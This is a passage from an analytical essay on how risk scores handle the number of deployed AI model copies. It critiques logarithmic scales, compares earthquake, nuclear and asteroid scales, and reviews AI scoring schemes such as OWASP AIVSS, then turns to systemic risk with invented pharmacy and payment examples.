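The scale has no value for zero copies, because no power of ten equals zero. A common fix is to use log₁₀(1 + N), which gives 0 for no copies, 0.30 for one copy and almost exactly 3 for a thousand. However, adding 1 makes the distance between scores depend on the unit of counting. A thousand copies and a million copies are 3 steps apart if the assessor counts single copies, but only 2.7 steps apart if the assessor counts in thousands. Without the added 1, they are 3 steps apart in either unit. It may be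 simpler to list undeployed models separately.

### Two places to put the logarithm

Most risk scores need to combine the number of copies with the harm that each one does. If h is the expected harm per copy over a stated period, N copies cause an expected total of hN. Two formulas for a score look much alike:

log₁₀(hN)

h × log₁₀ N

They can rank the same deployments in opposite orders. Compare 1,000 copies of a dangerous model with a million copies of a mild one:

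| | Dangerous model | Mild model |
|---|---|---|
| Copies (N) | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Expected harm per copy (h) | 100 | 1 |
| Total expected harm (hN) | 100,000 | 1 million |
| log₁₀(hN) | 5 | 6 |
| h × log₁₀ N | 300 | 6 |

The mild model causes ten times as much harm in total, and log₁₀(hN) correctly scores it one point higher. The score rises whenever total harm rises, so it ranks models in the same order as total harm does, and raising ten to the power of the score recovers the total.

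The product h × log₁₀ N gives the dangerous model a score 50 times as high as the mild one. This score measures total harm only if harm grows with the logarithm of the number of copies, so that going from 1,000 copies to a million adds only as much harm as going from one copy to 1,000. The mild model would need 10³⁰⁰ copies to reach a score of 300, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

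Harm could grow roughly logarithmically if the second copy did half as much harm as the first, the third did a third as much, and so on. A million copies would then together do only about 14 times as much harm as the first copy alone. Something like this might happen if an operator installed copies in the most hazardous workplaces first. An assessor would need evidence of such a specific pattern before building it into a score.

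The product also gives a single copy a score of 0 however dangerous it is, because log₁₀ 1 is 0. The ranking also depends on the unit used to count copies. Counting in thousands gives the two deployments sizes of 1 and 1,000, with logarithms of 0 and 3, so the dangerous model's score falls to 0 and the mild model now ranks higher. The unit does not affect log₁₀(hN), because the harm per thousand copies multiplied by the number of thousands gives the same total.

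Severity levels make this mistake easy to miss. If each level stands for ten times as much harm as the one below, the level is already a logarithm, and the assessor should add it to log₁₀ N. If the dangerous model has a severity level of 2 and the mild one has a level of 0, adding correctly gives 5 and 6, while multiplying gives 6 and 0.

### What one more copy adds

When harms simply add up, the millionth copy contributes the same expected harm as the first, but it raises the logarithm far less. The second copy raises log₁₀ N by 0.30. When N is large, one more copy raises it by about 0.43/N, so the millionth adds only 0.00000043. Managers who look only at the score could easily conclude that further growth adds almost no risk.

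Even harm that can happen only once does not justify such a steep decline. In the earlier trade-secret example, the millionth copy still adds 37% as much risk as the first.

Halving each copy's failure rate lowers the base-10 logarithm of expected harm by 0.30 whatever the size of the deployment, but it prevents more harm when there are more copies. A regulator who gave equal credit for equal reductions in the score would ignore this difference, so it is better to convert scores back to expected harm before comparing costs and benefits.

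A small difference in the score can also matter. Deployments of 900 and 1,100 copies score 2.95 and 3.04, which both round to 3, but in the branching model the threshold for runaway failures lies between them. A regulator could require action at exactly 3.00, but this would work only with an accurate count. If the count could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the score could be off by 0.30, more than three times the gap between the two deployments' scores.

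### Averages and totals

Averaging two logarithms gives the logarithm of the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two numbers' product:

(log₁₀ a + log₁₀ b) / 2 = log₁₀ √(ab)

If one deployment has an expected loss of $100 and another $1 million, their scores are 2 and 6. The average score is 4, which corresponds to $10,000, but the average of the two losses is $500,050, about 50 times as much.

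If one expert estimates a loss at $100 and another at $1 million, the geometric mean, $10,000, may be a fair summary of their opinions. But it would be a poor basis for setting aside money, because if each expert is equally likely to be right, the expected loss is $500,050. Averaging logarithms is therefore most misleading when estimates differ by several powers of ten, which is also when a logarithmic scale is most convenient.

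Adding the scores of separate deployments does not give their total risk either. Adding 2 and 6 gives 8, or $100 million, because adding logarithms multiplies the underlying amounts. To find the total, an assessor has to convert each score back into dollars, add the dollars and take the logarithm of the result:

log₁₀(10² + 10⁶) ≈ 6.00004

Ten deployments that each score 6 have a combined score of 7, not 60, because their totals have to be added before taking the logarithm. Adding the logarithms themselves is correct only for factors that multiply to give a single total, such as the number of copies and the harm per copy.

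### Other shapes for a scale

The table shows how several alternatives to the logarithm score three deployments. Their units differ, so the numbers can be compared only within a row. The banded scale has boundaries at 10,000 and 10 million copies, the capped scale stops at a million copies, and the levelling scale uses a failure rate p of one in a million per copy.

| Scale | 1,000 copies | 1 million copies | 1 billion copies | Growth of harm it suits |
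|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: N | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion | Separate failures whose harms add up |
| Power law: N² | 1 million | 1 trillion | 10¹⁸ | Every pair of copies can interact harmfully |
| Power law: N^0.5 | 32 | 1,000 | 32,000 | Typical deviation from the average when copies fail independently |
| Logarithmic: log₁₀ N | 3 | 6 | 9 | Each new copy adds harm in proportion to 1/N |
| Banded | 1 | 2 | 3 | Harm jumps at known numbers of copies |
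| Capped | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 million | Harm adds up until nothing is left to damage |
| Levelling: 1 − (1 − p)^N | 0.001 | 0.63 | Nearly 1 | Harm that can happen only once |

A logarithm and a levelling scale both flatten as N grows, but they are similar only for large deployments. Between 1,000 and a million copies, the logarithm doubles while the levelling scale grows by a factor of hundreds.

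A power law, N^a, is more flexible because an assessor can estimate the exponent a from data. A tenfold increase in copies multiplies harm by 10^a, so if harm rises twentyfold, a is about 1.3. Extrapolating from such an estimate is risky because the exponent can change with the number of copies. In the branching example, it is about 1.4 between 100 and 500 copies but about 3.7 between 500 and 900, so a power law fitted to the smaller deployments would badly underestimate failures in the larger ones.

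Bands are easy to explain and to attach rules to, but they discard information. Chesley and colleagues object that, on whole-number scales, events with the same value may be far apart and almost identical events may fall on opposite sides of a boundary. In the table's banded scale, 10,000 and 9.9 million copies both get level 2, while 9,999 copies get level 1. The steps between levels may also be unequal. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), the upper limits of six severity levels rise by factors that grow from about 34 to about 233.

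A cap is reasonable if the harm has a limit. For example, a fault that exposes medical records can't expose more records than exist. If the harm has no such limit, a cap hides differences among the largest harms. The top severity level in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, runs from more than a million deaths to an existential threat to humanity. Assessors sometimes limit a score mainly for convenience. *CORTEX* (2025), for instance, puts every input on a scale from 0 to 1 so the result is easy to use in dashboards.

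One deployment may need several of these scales, since some of its harms may add up across copies while others can happen only once. The assessor should then estimate separately how each loss grows with the number of copies, add the losses and, if a compact score is useful, take the logarithm of the total.

### Earthquake magnitude

Seismologists have used a logarithmic scale since Charles Richter introduced earthquake magnitude in 1935. Each whole step means ten times the amplitude of the waves a seismograph records, but about 32 times the energy. The US Geological Survey (USGS) compares earthquakes of magnitude 8.7 and 5.8 in *"Try It Yourself" Calculator*. The larger one has 794 times the amplitude and about 23,000 times the energy, which is what knocks down buildings. Anyone who took each step to mean ten times the energy would underestimate the difference in energy by a factor of nearly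 30.

National Geographic's *What Earthquake Maps Should Really Look Like* says people struggle to understand differences between earthquake magnitudes, partly because many maps do not draw them to scale. A logarithmic score for the number of copies, N, could mislead in the same way. If harm grows with the square of N, an increase of one in log₁₀ N means a hundredfold increase in harm. The score therefore needs a label stating what quantity it measures, preferably with the quantity itself next to it.

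The same confusion appears in a scale for technologies proposed by the writer Nate Silver, which thezvi discusses in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. The scale runs from 1 to 10, with AI that takes control from humans at 10. Silver describes a magnitude 7 earthquake as ten times more powerful than a magnitude 6, which is true of amplitude but not of energy. More seriously, nobody has specified a measurable quantity for his scale, so when Silver rates the blockchain above the microwave oven and thezvi disagrees, no measurement can settle the matter.

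Earthquakes of the same magnitude can also do very different amounts of damage. USGS's *The Severity of an Earthquake* points out that one that kills many people in a city may have the same magnitude as one that only frightens wildlife in a remote area. Seismologists use a separate scale, intensity, for the effects at each place. USGS's *Earthquake Magnitude, Energy Release, and Shaking Intensity* explains that the magnitude 6.7 Northridge earthquake in California shook a wider area more intensely than the magnitude 6.8 Nisqually earthquake in Washington because it was closer to the surface. Similarly, the harm from an AI system depends on what its copies can control as well as how many there are.

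Zero on a logarithmic scale represents a reference amount rather than nothing. *Magnitude and Intensity*, from the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, explains that earthquake magnitude has no meaningful zero because it compares each earthquake with an arbitrary reference. Similarly, if N is the number of deployed copies, a score of 0 for log₁₀ N means one copy, which may be enough to cause a disaster.

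USGS also shows how to combine logarithmic scores. It adds the energies, not the magnitudes, of all the earthquakes in about 110 years and finds that the total equals the energy of one earthquake of about magnitude 9.95. An earthquake of magnitude 9.5 would release about a fifth of that total.

### The nuclear event scale

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) rates events from level 1 (an anomaly) to level 7 (a major accident). Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. For large releases of radioactive material, the International Atomic Energy Agency's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) suggests boundaries at 500, 5,000 and 50,000 terabecquerels, a unit of radioactivity, after converting each release into an equivalent amount of iodine-131. Any release above the last boundary is level 7, however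 large it is.

INES is an unusually close precedent for scoring the reach of an AI model because it has a rule for the number of people affected. For radiation doses too low to injure tissue directly, the assessor starts with the level for one exposed person. The rating rises by one level if at least 10 people were exposed and by two levels, the maximum under this rule, if at least 100 were. For example, if 15 members of the public each receive 20 millisieverts, the rating rises from 2 to 3. Exposing either 100 or 100,000 people to that dose would give level 4, unless the amount of material released justified a higher level. A similar rule for AI would not distinguish between a fault that reaches 100 people and one that reaches 100 million.

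The manual also lets assessors add one level for factors such as common-cause failure when an event has weakened safeguards without causing harm. One level is nominally a factor of ten, but in the earlier aircraft example, even a 1% share of common-cause failures made a joint failure about 1,000 times as likely. Adding one level may therefore be far too little.

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) checked INES against a database of 174 nuclear accidents, 72 of which had ratings. Financial damage rose on average by a factor of only about 2.7 per level, and the damage at levels 3 and 4 was statistically indistinguishable. Among the smaller number of accidents with radiation estimates, the amount released rose about 50-fold per level. The comparison with damage is a little unfair because INES does not measure financial loss, as the researchers acknowledge.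 Still, the results show that a scale with equal steps in one kind of harm may have very unequal steps in another.

The cap at level 7 causes a larger problem. The 2011 Fukushima accident accounted for nearly 60% of the damage in the database. It would need a level of 10.6 to fit the trend among the other accidents, because its damage was about 35 times what the trend predicts for level 7. Wheatley and colleagues prefer a continuous scale with no upper limit, log₁₀(20R), where R is the radioactivity released in terabecquerels. This scale would separate the largest releases, but it still would not measure their cost.

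The IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* manual describes the scale as a tool for communicating with the public. It warns against using INES to compare the safety of facilities or countries, or to trigger emergency action, so the scale isn't meant to do everything people ask of an AI risk score. The manual explains that serious events are too few, and minor ones too inconsistently reported, for reliable comparisons. Similar gaps in AI incident reports would make rankings based on them equally doubtful.

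### The Palermo scale for asteroids

Astronomers use two scales for possible asteroid impacts. The Torino scale gives the public a whole number from 0 to 10. Specialists use the Palermo scale, which Chesley and colleagues introduced to avoid the problems of whole-number bands. It compares the chance of a particular impact with the background risk, the average rate at which objects with at least the same energy hit the Earth. *The Palermo Technical Impact Hazard Scale* gives the formula:

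PS = log₁₀[P / (f × T)]

P is the probability of the impact, f is the background frequency per year and T is the number of years until the possible impact. A value of 0 means the impact is as likely as a background impact in the intervening years. At −2 it is 1% as likely, and at +2 it is 100 times as likely. Larger impacts are rarer, so f falls as the energy rises.

Two cases from Chesley and colleagues show the effect. An early calculation gave the small object 2000 SG344 a 1 in 500 chance of hitting the Earth in 2030, which produced a value of −2.59. The much larger asteroid 1997 XF11 had only a 1 in 50,000 chance of hitting in 2040 but a higher value, −0.45, because impacts of that size are so rare. Astronomers later used archival images to rule out the XF11 impact.

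The Palermo scale also has an official method for combining risks correctly, which converts each value back into a relative risk, adds the risks and takes the logarithm of the sum. The asteroid 2001 VK5 had eight possible impact dates with values between −2.94 and −0.62, and this method gives a combined value of −0.52. Adding the eight values directly would give −16.66, and each additional possible impact date would have made the asteroid look safer.

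An AI assessor could also compare a deployment's expected harm with a background level. If pharmacists working alone would miss 10,000 dangerous drug combinations a year, and AI checkers in the same pharmacies miss 1,000, the score is log₁₀(1,000/10,000), or −1. This allows for scale better than log₁₀ N does, because a larger deployment also replaces more human mistakes. But the harm can be large even when the relative score is low, and 1,000 missed combinations could still cause many deaths. Chesley and colleagues therefore report the expected energy of an impact as well as its Palermo value. They estimate that the asteroid Eros has about a one-in-a-million chance of hitting Earth around a million years from now. The expected energy is equivalent to 160 million tons of TNT, yet the Palermo value is only −3.9.

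The choice of background can distort the score over time. Chesley and colleagues use the long-term average risk from all asteroids and comets rather than the risk from undiscovered ones, which falls as astronomers find more of them. If an AI assessor updated the background every year to include harm from AI, the score could stay at 0 while the harm grew. A fixed baseline from before deployment would avoid this, but it exists only for harms that people already caused without AI. For an attack that requires thousands of coordinated agents, there may be no earlier rate to divide by.

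## How current AI risk scores treat scale

A score for aggregate harm should rise if an operator runs a thousand times as many copies of a model and keeps everything else the same. Several published scores for AI systems barely change in this case, and one can even improve.

### A score for flaws in AI agents

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, has developed a score called AIVSS for flaws in AI agents. The latest version appears to be 0.8, which Huang (2026) dates to 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

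The calculation starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Version 4.0 bases the score on how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and how badly this would affect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and services. It rates damage to the flawed system separately from damage to connected systems.

The assessor then rates the agent on ten factors, giving each a 0 if it is absent, 0.5 if it is limited and 1 if it is fully present:

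- autonomy, or acting without human approval;
- access to powerful tools;
- control through natural language;
- use of information about its surroundings to make decisions;
- unpredictable behaviour;
- opacity, or a lack of records that explain its decisions;
- memory that persists between sessions;
- the ability to take on different identities or permissions;
- interaction with other agents;
- the ability to modify itself.

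The sum of the ten ratings determines how much of the gap between the CVSS base score and 10 the agent's abilities fill:

uplift = (10 − base) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

score = (base + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it and 0.5 if the danger is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. OWASP recommends a threat multiplier of 0.97 and a mitigation factor of 1 unless the assessor has evidence for other values.

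Take a flaw with a base score of 8.0 in an agent whose factors add up to 7, with the recommended multiplier and no mitigation:

uplift = (10 − 8.0) × 0.7 × 0.97 = 1.358

score = 8.0 + 1.358 = 9.358, or 9.4 after rounding

The score is 9.4 whether the operator runs one copy or a million, because none of the inputs is a count of copies. The CVSS ratings for connected systems do account for an agent's reach, and OWASP tells assessors to consider every system that a compromised agent could affect. But the highest rating is "high", so if damage to one connected system is enough for that rating, damage to a thousand more can't raise it.

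Safeguards have a much larger effect. Strong mitigation lowers the same flaw's score to 6.3, which moves it from critical (9.0 to 10.0) past high (7.0 to 8.9) to medium. That score is below the CVSS base score of 8.0, even though OWASP describes the base score as a floor.

### Coordination and number

The factor for interaction with other agents comes closest to measuring scale, but it rates how an agent coordinates with others. An isolated instance gets 0, an agent that coordinates with one or two known agents gets 0.5, and an agent in a complex system or swarm gets 1. If a million pharmacies each run an isolated prescription checker, every checker gets 0.

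Even the highest interaction rating changes the score very little. Suppose the factor sum of 7 in the example included a 0 for interaction, and the operator then connects the copies into a swarm. The sum rises to 8, which raises the score from 9.4 to 9.6. Both scores are in the critical band, and OWASP advises assessors to treat scores within a band as equivalent. Connecting copies can turn isolated failures into large outbreaks, as in the branching model, so a change of 0.2 seems far too small.

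Two of OWASP's examples apply this factor more loosely than its definition allows. In one, an attacker plants malicious code in a software library, and the factor is 1 because the code may spread to many agents built with that library. In the other, a programming error leaves gaps in the activity logs of many parallel instances, and the factor is again 1 because incidents are harder to reconstruct when more instances are involved. Neither case requires the agents to coordinate. Both are closer to common-cause failures, which none of the ten factors obviously covers.

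An assessor who followed the definition strictly could give both examples a 0 for this factor. The library flaw would still score 9.7 after rounding, and the logging flaw would fall from 8.3 to 7.8, still in the high band. The disagreement hardly changes the scores, but only because the factor has so little influence.

### What AIVSS can rank

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal and tells assessors not to average them. But the AIVSS formula itself adds ten ordinal ratings, which treats limited autonomy as exactly half as dangerous as full autonomy, and full autonomy as exactly as dangerous as full opacity.

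AIVSS is meant to rank individual flaws so that an organisation knows which to deal with first, not to rate a population of agents. If two flaws affect every copy of the same agent, the number of copies does not change their order, because it multiplies the expected harm from each by the same amount.

The number of deployed copies matters when it differs between flaws. Suppose one flaw scores 9.7 and affects an experimental agent with ten copies, while another scores 8.3 and affects an agent with a million. AIVSS ranks the first flaw higher, but fixing the second may well prevent more harm. A security team would need to look up the number of copies separately.

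OWASP's guidance gives assessors some room to account for scale. It recommends that a committee combine the scores with its own judgement when classifying a system as high, moderate or low risk. It also recommends that organisations consider risks that appear only when components interact, and repeat the assessment after major changes, such as adding new agents or connecting outside services. The guidance does not explicitly list a large increase in the number of copies of an existing agent among these changes, though it would be a sensible addition.

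### Older scores that counted those affected

Some older security scores included a measure of how many systems or people a flaw affected. Version 2 of CVSS, from 2007, had an optional metric called target distribution, which depended on the share of an organisation's systems that were vulnerable. A flaw that would otherwise score 8.0 scored 2.0 if it affected up to 25% of the systems, 6.0 if it affected 26% to 75%, and 8.0 above that, so going from 25% to 26% tripled the score.

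The metric measured the share of an organisation's machines that were vulnerable, so ten out of ten got the same result as ten million out of ten million. Adding copies would change the score only if it also changed the share. In 2015, version 3 replaced the metric with a way for organisations to adjust the other ratings to their own circumstances.

Microsoft's DREAD rated threats on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. In a common version, each rating runs from 0 to 10 and the score is the average of the five, so going from no affected users to all of them adds at most 2 points. The rating is the same whether "all users" means a hundred people or a hundred million.

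Microsoft stopped using DREAD because people rated the same threat inconsistently. A count of copies should be easier to agree on than a judgement about whether a flaw affects "some" or "most" users, at least when one company runs all the copies. If anyone can download the model, the number of copies may be unknown.

### Scores for oversight and capacity

Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, a system for monitoring AI agents while they run, use a score to decide how closely to watch each agent. Their Agency-Risk Index covers autonomy, adaptability and continuity (the ability to keep information between sessions). An assessor rates four capabilities from 0 to 3 in each area, divides each area's total by 12, and averages the three results. An agent with totals of 12, 6 and 3 gets:

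(1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3 ≈ 0.58

This puts it in the third of four tiers, where it receives more monitoring than agents in the lower two. Adding copies does not change the index, which is reasonable because an agent's abilities largely determine what to monitor. But more copies take more work to monitor. If each copy raises a false alarm once every 1,000 days, a million copies raise 1,000 a day, and the index does not measure whether anyone has time to check them.

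A score can also improve as a system grows. In *Introducing the LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI) for Trustworthy AI*, Ahi, Agrawal and Valizadeh (2026) propose an index in which a higher value means a system is more ready for deployment. One of its risk terms is e^(−x/λ), where x is the system's throughput and λ is the target for industrial use. The term falls from 0.90 at a tenth of the target to almost zero at 100 times the target, so a thousandfold increase in throughput raises the index if nothing else changes. Rewarding throughput makes sense when measuring whether a system can cope with heavy use, but the index would be misleading as a measure of harm because it includes security failures only as rates.

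### Bands for likelihood and severity

A method from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, described in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, can account for scale more directly. It borrows from the nuclear and aerospace industries, where engineers trace the chain of events that could lead to an accident and estimate the probability of each step. For an AI system, the assessor describes possible paths to harm, then assigns each outcome levels of likelihood and severity. A table converts these into a risk level from 0 to 9.

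The likelihood levels run from 0 to 8 and apply to a stated period, such as one or five years. Level 8 covers chances from 1 in 10 up to certainty, and level 7 covers 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. The ranges continue down in powers of ten to level 1, which has a lower limit of 1 in 100 million. Level 0 covers anything less likely than 1 in a trillion. The published table has no level for chances between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion, though the chance of a harmful event for a single copy could easily fall in that range.

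The six severity levels become progressively wider. Their upper limits come from Fibonacci numbers, a sequence in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The first limit is 21, and each later one multiplies the previous limit by the next number in the sequence: 34, 55, 89, 144 and 233. The framework rounds the results and uses them as numbers of deaths:

| Severity level | Starts at | Upper limit before rounding |
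|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 death | 21 |
| 2. Tragic | 20 deaths | 714 |
| 3. Severe | 700 deaths | 39,270 |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 deaths | about 3.5 million |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million deaths | about 503 million |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million deaths | about 117 billion |

The last limit is far larger than the world's population, so level 6 is effectively open-ended. According to the paper, the widening steps reflect how AI harms can cascade from local incidents to the whole of civilisation. That may be a good reason to cover a vast range with six levels, but such wide steps make the scale less sensitive to differences among large harms. A rise from 50,000 deaths to 3 million does not change the level, while a rise from 10 to 600 does.

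The framework also defines these levels for other kinds of harm. Most of the financial thresholds correspond to $10 million per death, but level 4 starts at $40 billion, where that rate would give $400 billion. The thresholds for people who lose their jobs for a year or more rise to 12 million at level 4 and then fall to 15,000 at level 5. That drop must be a mistake, and the level 4 financial threshold may be one too. An assessor would have to correct the job-loss thresholds before using the table, because otherwise 20,000 job losses would qualify as extreme.

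### Where the number of users enters

The number of users can affect both the severity and likelihood ratings. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* suggests the number of affected users as one basis for estimating severity. For likelihood, the assessor should consider how often each step towards the harm has an opportunity to occur, which usually increases with the number of copies.

Imagine that each copy of an industrial control agent has a 1 in 5 million chance per year of causing an accident that kills 30 people. Assume that the copies fail independently:

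| Copies | Chance of at least one accident in a year | Expected deaths | Risk level for one accident | Risk level for the year's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 5 million | 0.000006 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.006 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 million | 18% | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 billion | Nearly 100% | 6,000 | 5 | 7 |

The first thousandfold increase raises the risk level by three and the second by two. The effect of the third depends on how the assessor defines the outcome. If the outcome is an accident that kills 30 people, the likelihood is already in the top band with a million copies, so the risk level stays at 5. If the outcome is the total number of deaths in a year, the severity rises from level 2 to level 3 and the risk level reaches 7. The framework permits either definition, so two careful assessors could disagree by two levels about the same deployment.

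The framework also lists ways harm can spread or grow. One entry, "correlation", covers harms that do not show up in tests but can emerge from correlated decisions across many users, instances or executions. Another, "accumulation", covers small harms that add up to a major one. These entries address the weaknesses of a simple count quite well, but only the more elaborate versions of the procedure require them, and the version the paper recommends for standard assessments leaves them out. The form for describing the system also has no separate field for the number of copies.

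The final report gives the highest risk level among all the outcomes. This avoids averaging ordinal numbers and prevents many minor risks from obscuring a serious one. However, ten outcomes at level 5 produce the same headline result as one. A second table shows the difference by listing how many outcomes the assessor placed at each combination of likelihood and severity.

### Severity anchors in an expert survey

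*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also based its ratings on total harm. It surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each kind of risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030.

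The upper three levels had these anchors, among others:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |

The severe level is so wide that a harm causing 200 deaths would still be rated severe if it caused 200,000. On the probabilistic framework's six-level scale, the same increase would move it from level 2 to level 4.

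The two scales also compare money and lives very differently. The survey's catastrophic level equates a loss of $100 billion with a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. The framework usually uses $10 million per death, which would equate the same loss with only 10,000 deaths. The survey's researchers acknowledge that their anchors may not be equivalent across kinds of harm. The difference between the scales matters for widely deployed models because a million copies may cause many small financial losses without killing anyone, and the total could reach the top of one scale but only the middle of the other.

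A financial threshold can also become outdated as harm grows. The researchers first set the lower limit for a catastrophic loss at $10 billion. After pilot tests, they raised it to $100 billion because some existing risks were already estimated to cause more than $10 billion in damage a year. They kept the upper limit of the severe level at $10 billion, so losses between $10 billion and $100 billion have no level.

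In a scenario with no additional measures against AI risks, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. The researchers caution that small changes to the anchors could move individual risks above or below 10%. The scenario did not specify how many AI systems would be running by 2030. Growth in deployment should have influenced the answers, but readers cannot tell how much growth each expert assumed, or update the results if the real number of systems is ten times higher than assumed.

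### A separate term for the number of copies

When harms add up across copies, a score could include the number of copies, N, by adding log₁₀ N to log₁₀ h, where h is the expected harm per copy. For the industrial control agent, h is 0.000006 deaths a year, so the score is −5.2 for one copy, −2.2 for a thousand, 0.8 for a million and 3.8 for a billion. Unlike the risk levels in the table, this score keeps rising with the number of copies even when an accident is almost certain.

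The probabilistic framework could partly account for the number of copies without a new formula. Each likelihood level stands for a factor of ten, so an assessor can estimate the chance that one copy causes an accident and move up three levels for a thousand copies. This works only while the chance of at least one accident among all the copies remains small. Once that chance approaches certainty, the assessor has to estimate the total harm instead and count further growth as an increase in severity.

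Adding the number of deployed copies, N, to AIVSS as another factor would barely change the score. If OWASP introduced an eleventh factor equal to log₁₀ N divided by 9, it would reach 1 at a billion copies. With a base score of 8.0 and a threat multiplier of 0.97, growth from a thousand copies to a million would raise the score by only 0.06. Adding log₁₀ N directly to the final score would have a larger effect, but the result would be arbitrary because an AIVSS point does not represent a fixed amount of harm.

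For an ordinal score, it would be better to publish the number of copies next to it, for example "9.4, about a million copies". A security team could then see when a flaw with a slightly lower score affects far more copies. The formula is more useful for a score based on expected harm, provided that h is the harm from one copy. If the assessor already used the number of users to estimate severity, adding log₁₀ N counts the same growth twice.

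## Whether a count of copies can reveal systemic harm

If harms simply add up, a score that includes the number of copies can measure aggregate harm. Systemic harm is harder to score, because a market or a health service can fail while most of its parts still work. Whether the number of copies helps predict such a failure depends partly on the definition of "systemic", which varies among researchers.

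### What the definitions have in common

The concept of systemic risk comes mainly from finance, where bank runs and the 2008 crisis showed how losses at one institution can spread to others. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) collects seven definitions from finance and other fields. Kaufman and Scott define systemic risk as the risk of breakdown in an entire system rather than in its individual parts. Schwarcz describes losses that pass along a chain of institutions or markets. Helbing describes a network of N connected components whose failures depend on one another.

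Hacker and colleagues draw four features from the literature:

- The harm affects a large part of a system.
- The harm can be collective, meaning that it exceeds the sum of the harms to individuals.
- The harm may be irreversible.
- Connections within the system let failures spread in ways that are hard to predict.

A count of copies is directly relevant only to the size of the harm. Harm can seemingly be systemic without being irreversible, since none of the seven definitions mentions irreversibility, and banking systems have recovered from plainly systemic crises.

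Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, define systemic risks more broadly, as large-scale threats that can affect entire societies or economies. They reviewed 86 papers and found 13 categories, including environmental harm, structural discrimination and loss of control. By this definition, a harm can be systemic just because it is large enough. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reserve the term for threats that no single actor intended and that emerge as AI becomes part of larger systems. They would class a deliberate cyberattack on a power grid as misuse, even if the whole grid failed.

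Hacker and colleagues also distinguish four levels at which AI can create systemic risk. The number of copies is more informative at some levels than at others:

| Level | Example | What the number of copies shows |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | One biased model influences hiring, lending and content moderation | How widely the bias could spread |
| Several models | Investors' models, trained on similar data, all sell at once | Too little, if the assessor counts each model separately |
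| Model and platform | A recommendation system promotes whatever holds attention and creates echo chambers | Little about how many people see each output |
| Model and institution | A predictive policing system sends officers to places that biased records pick out | Almost nothing, since one copy could direct a whole force |

### Sudden failure and slow accumulation

Systemic harm can be sudden, as when a payment system fails, or gradual, as when public trust in the news declines over decades. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) makes a similar distinction for existential risks, which threaten human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. The usual "decisive" hypothesis concerns an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Under Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society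 until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

The collapse may be sudden in both cases, but in the accumulative case a small trigger can be enough, because earlier harms have already weakened the institutions that would normally absorb it. Kasirzadeh includes manipulation, misinformation, surveillance and discrimination among these earlier harms, which researchers usually treat as separate from existential risk.

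Any score that adds up small harms can miss systemic harm, because the harm from each error depends on how many came before it. Kasirzadeh illustrates expected loss with a 1% chance of incorrect medical advice and an average liability claim of $500,000, which gives $5,000 per consultation. At that rate, a million consultations would have an expected cost of $5 billion. That total might be a fair estimate of the compensation bill, but it would not show whether patients had stopped trusting doctors, or how close the health service was to a point where one more scandal would empty its clinics.

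Kasirzadeh does not estimate where such thresholds lie, so the hypothesis gives a reason to doubt simple addition but no number to replace it.

The next four cases use invented figures to test the score N × p × h, where N is the number of copies, p is the failure rate and h is the harm per failure.

### One model or many

In each of two countries, 10,000 pharmacies each run one copy of a prescription checker. Each copy fails on one day in 10,000, and a failure costs $1,000, so each country's risk score is $1,000 a day. Country A's pharmacies all use the same model, while country B's use 100 unrelated models, with 100 copies of each. A tenth of each copy's failures come from faults that disable every copy of its model at once.

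The score is the same for both countries. In country A, all 10,000 checkers fail together about once in 270 years. In country B, some group of 100 fails together about once in 2.7 years, but a national failure practically never happens. Patients can go to another pharmacy if 100 checkers fail, but not if all of them do. If a national failure would cause an extra $1 billion of damage, that damage adds $10,000 a day to A's expected loss, ten times the score.

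A count of copies can reveal systemic harm only if the assessor also records the largest number of copies that one fault could disable and how often such a fault occurs. Counting the brands in use is not enough, because different companies' models share many of their errors, and 100 different models might all run in one data centre.

### One copy at a hub

Suppose a single copy of an AI system schedules payments between a country's banks. It has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a year, and a repair costs $1 million, so its score is $1,000 a year. A million AI shopping assistants each have the same chance of failing, but each failure loses only $10. Their combined score is $10,000 a year, which makes them look ten times as risky as the payment system.

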